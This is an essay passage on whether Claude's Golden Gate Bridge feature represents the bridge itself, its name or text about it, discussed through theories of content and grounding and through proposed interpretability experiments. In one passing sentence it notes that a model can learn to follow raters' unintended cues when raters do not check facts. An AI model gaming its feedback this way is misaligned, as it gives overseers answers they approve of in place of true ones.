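The feature responds to photographs even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text. To test other languages, they gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In each language, this feature had the highest average activity of any in the autoencoder.

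To check the label, Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's firings, from 0 if the Golden Gate Bridge was irrelevant to the text to 3 if the label fitted cleanly. Strong firings fitted well, but some weak ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", since by this rating the bridge was irrelevant in the median case.

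A reader replied that a fairer measure would weight each firing by its strength, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the feature fires 900 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 100 times at strength 20 on text about the bridge. Text about the bridge then accounts for only 10 percent of the firings but 69 percent of the total activity (2,000 of 2,900 units).

Neither figure explains the weak firings. Templeton and colleagues suggest that they might reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, reflect related ideas, or come from interference between features with overlapping directions. A low-confidence guess is hardly a mistake, and interference may just be noise. On Millikan's theory, a feature's content depends on the occasions when the feature was useful, so the weak firings might not affect it.

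Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude's replies focus on the bridge and, at the extreme, made Claude claim to be the bridge. The feature could have these effects whether it stood for the bridge, for words about the bridge or for nothing definite.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for opposites that the three languages share, along with separate features for the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. Shared features can therefore affect the model's output, which their firing in many languages does not show by itself.

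### Rival contents

The Golden Gate Bridge feature could be about the physical bridge, or about the words for it in any language. It could also be about the passage or picture Claude is processing, and mean roughly "this concerns the bridge". Or it could have no content and only make Claude more likely to produce words about the bridge.

The feature's response to the photographs is evidence against its being about the words, since a picture need not contain any. Its response to the six languages is evidence against its being about any particular spelling. The other candidates fit both results. Theories of content differ on which of them is right and on what evidence would help.

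| Theory | Content of the feature | Reason | Test against the nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A text or picture of the bridge, if only strong firings count | Strong firings reliably indicate one | Against *San Francisco landmark*: see whether other landmarks ever cause strong firings |
| Function, after training on text alone | The passage concerns the bridge | Detecting the topic helped to predict the text | Against *the bridge itself*: train a model on documents that share an error about the bridge, and see whether it repeats the error |
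| Function, after human feedback | The bridge itself | People rewarded true answers about it | Against *what raters will accept*: compare raters who check the facts with raters who don't |
| Structure | The bridge as one place among others | The feature's relations to its neighbors match the city's layout, and the model uses them | Against *patterns of word use*: shift the directions to fit one or the other, and see which helps more |
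| Conceptual role | The concept of the bridge | Its links to concepts such as *San Francisco* and *suspension* | Against *famous bridge*: swap in another bridge, and see whether the linked answers change together |
| Content as a gloss | Whichever content suits the researcher's question | The mechanism and its surroundings already explain the behavior | None, if both contents fit the facts |
| Searle's view | None of its own | Formal operations do not produce understanding | None, since a program without understanding would give the same results |
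| Bruner's view | No meaning in his sense | People make meaning together | None on the feature alone |

The structural view has some evidence of the kind it needs. Templeton and colleagues found that the features with directions similar to this one included several for particular places in San Francisco. But this similarity does not show that Claude used the relations between these features, or that those relations match the city's layout rather than the way people write about it.

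### Separating the bridge from its name

Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge usually name it, so a researcher would have to write passages that separate the name from the bridge. One might describe the orange suspension bridge between San Francisco and Marin County without naming it. Another might be about a card club called the Golden Gate Bridge Club. The table gives invented figures for the feature's average activity.

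| | About the bridge | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the name | 9 | 2 |
| Does not contain the name | 7 | 0 |

Changing the subject but keeping the name lowers the activity by 7, while removing the name but keeping the subject lowers it by only 2, so this feature would respond mainly to the subject. If the activity had been 8 for the card players and 1 for the unnamed bridge, the feature would respond mainly to the name.

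The passage should mention the card games before the name, because Claude's activation at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Its activation at "Golden Gate Bridge" can't reflect the word "Club" that follows. The researcher would also need many new descriptions, because a famous description might be so closely tied to the name that it works as another name.

The six Wikipedia sentences all name the bridge, so they leave the bottom row of the table empty. The photographs help more. Templeton and colleagues did separate a name from what it stands for when they studied a feature for addition in computer code. The feature fired on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when the code defined it as multiplying them. It also fired when "bar" called another function to do the adding. When they amplified the feature, Claude said that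 a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

Even if the bridge feature passes the test, it might only be preparing Claude to write the bridge's name. To check this, the researcher could describe the bridge and ask whether its main span is longer than a kilometer, allowing only "yes" or "no". The correct answer is "yes", because the span is 1,280 meters. The researcher could then replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge, whose main span is 486 meters. If Claude then answers "no", a tendency to write about one bridge or the other would not explain the change.

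The bridge is harder to separate from what people write about it. A concept alone is neither true nor false, so we have to look at answers that the feature helps to produce. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Its internal states are the same whichever task we say it has, so examining them more closely will not tell us which is right. Williams looks to the model's training for the answer.

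### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also look to training in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The problem is how a model's lists of numbers could be about anything outside language. It comes from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

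Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | Example |
|---|---|
| Referential | A connection between a state and the Golden Gate Bridge itself |
| Sensorimotor | A connection between the state and a representation of how the bridge looks |
| Relational | Connections between the state and others, such as those for "suspension" and "strait" |
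| Communicative | Two speakers making sure that they mean the same bridge |
| Epistemic | A connection between the state and a database entry on the bridge |

They single out referential grounding because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations. An image or a database entry still needs something to make it about the bridge. A network of related words has a further problem, because many networks are equally coherent and something has to determine which one fits our world.

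*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) connects two of these kinds more closely by arguing that people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations. A model can then distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. This explains how referential grounding might arise from text, but these relations would still need to be about the two cities and not just two patterns of writing.

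Coelho Mollo and Millière think an internal state has referential grounding only if it carries information about a thing in the world, perhaps indirectly, and training or evolution selected it for carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first requirement through text, because the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. Similarly, most people have never encountered enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

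The second requirement is harder to meet by predicting text alone, so their main argument relies on later training with human feedback. If this training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers about the Golden Gate Bridge, the state's function depends on what the bridge is like.

A model needs neither images nor a body for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have very rich sensorimotor grounding, but it would still only be predicting recordings. They conclude that images are not sufficient for reference either, and that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lacks it. That may be too strict, because a caption usually fits a photograph only if the photograph shows what the caption describes. Still,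 if they are right, Claude's response to photographs does not establish that the feature is about the bridge.

In a 2026 post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together, so training can select some of their internal states for guiding successful action. Coelho Mollo and Millière remain more tentative about models trained only to predict text, where their best examples come from board games.

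### An objection about what training selected

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's connection to the world comes from its human raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model that gives a false answer is penalized only through someone's judgment of its words.

Relying on someone else's judgment in training does not seem to prevent a state from being about the world. A handler rewards a detection dog for finding explosives, and the dog's state can be about the explosives even though the reward comes through the handler. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish how a state gets its content, which may depend on other people, from whether it has any. The danger is that the dog may learn to follow the handler's unintended cues instead. A model can likewise learn to follow the wrong cues if its raters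 do not check the facts.

A better objection is that human feedback may have changed the feature very little. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that training on such feedback mainly controls a model's output without significantly altering its internal representations. As evidence, Schüle notes that earlier GPT models, trained without human feedback, showed similar semantic abilities. Templeton and colleagues studied a version of Claude after its further training, but they report that their method also works on the model as it was before that training.

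Defenders can reply that selection can preserve a state as well as change it. But a feature might also survive training only because nothing selected against it, just as a scar can last for decades without helping anyone. To apply the argument to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, we need evidence that the feature, or the model's way of using it, lasted *because* it helped Claude give true answers.

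A researcher could test whether feedback influences the feature by training several copies of the same model, each with a different group of raters. One group would reward true answers about bridges, another would reward popular mistakes, and a third would never ask about bridges. If the feature and its effects were the same in all three copies, the feedback would have had no particular influence on them. If they differed according to which answers the raters rewarded, the argument from training would be much stronger.

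### How definite a frog's representation is

Philosophers disagree about what exactly a frog represents when it snaps at a fly, so it may be unreasonable to demand one exact content for a feature. Egan thinks no fact settles whether the frog represents *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Williams, however, uses Shea's theory to argue that the frog's task is to catch flies, or something nutritious. On this account, frogs kept the habit of snapping at dark things because those things were flies and flies are food. They would not have kept it if the things had merely been dark, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed at its task.

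This still leaves *fly* and *food*. Millikan favors *food*, because the rest of the frog needed food. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, favored *small, dark, moving thing*, because the frog's visual system evolved to detect such things. Experiments can establish what makes frogs snap and what nourishes them, but Millikan and Neander could accept all the results and still disagree.

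Some indeterminacy of this sort is acceptable. If nothing settles whether Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge alone or also its approach roads, the feature's content would be slightly vague, as the meanings of many words are, but a strong activation on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would still be an error.

The usual candidates for what the frog's state represents (a fly, food, or something small and dark) all describe one thing, but a bridge and text about it are two things. A closer parallel is whether the frog's state is about the fly or about the pattern of light on its retina. Theories based on function can support the first answer, because the same pattern without an insect would not feed the frog. But for a model trained only to predict text, success depends on the pattern in the text. If nothing decided between the bridge and the text, there would be no definite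 answer to whether the feature represents the world at all.

The choice of unit can also be indefinite. In the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders, a feature for popular tourist attractions responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists can likewise study the same body as organs, cells or molecules. But each unit could still have definite content. A feature for tourist attractions and a feature for the bridge alone could both be real and have different contents.

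### What experiments can narrow

Experiments can help determine whether the feature represents the bridge or its name, and whether it represents this bridge or landmarks in general. Researchers can also test whether Claude uses the feature's weak firings by removing them and measuring how well it predicts the text. These experiments don't require a complete theory of content, because competing interpretations lead to different predictions about what the model will do.

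Experiments can only partly settle whether the feature is about the bridge or about text describing it. Training several copies of a model could show whether the facts, the documents or the raters' opinions explain why a feature lasted. Someone who accepts Shea's theory would take this as strong evidence about the feature's content. Egan could accept the result as a fact about training and still treat the content as a gloss. Cojocariu would not accept it as evidence of content either, because he thinks that grounding comes from a living creature's encounters with the world and that no test in language can distinguish grounding from great skill with language.

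People can still have reasons for choosing one theory of content over another. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a theory for neural networks should distinguish content from correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify the vehicles, and help predict what interventions will do. A theory based on covariation alone fails the second requirement because of the disjunction problem. Egan's view meets these requirements better than it may seem to, since she identifies vehicles and allows for errors relative to a task. Her critics want a theory on which the system itself can be in error, regardless of what anyone is trying to explain. Experiments on the Golden Gate Bridge feature can't settle whether a theory should meet that further requirement.
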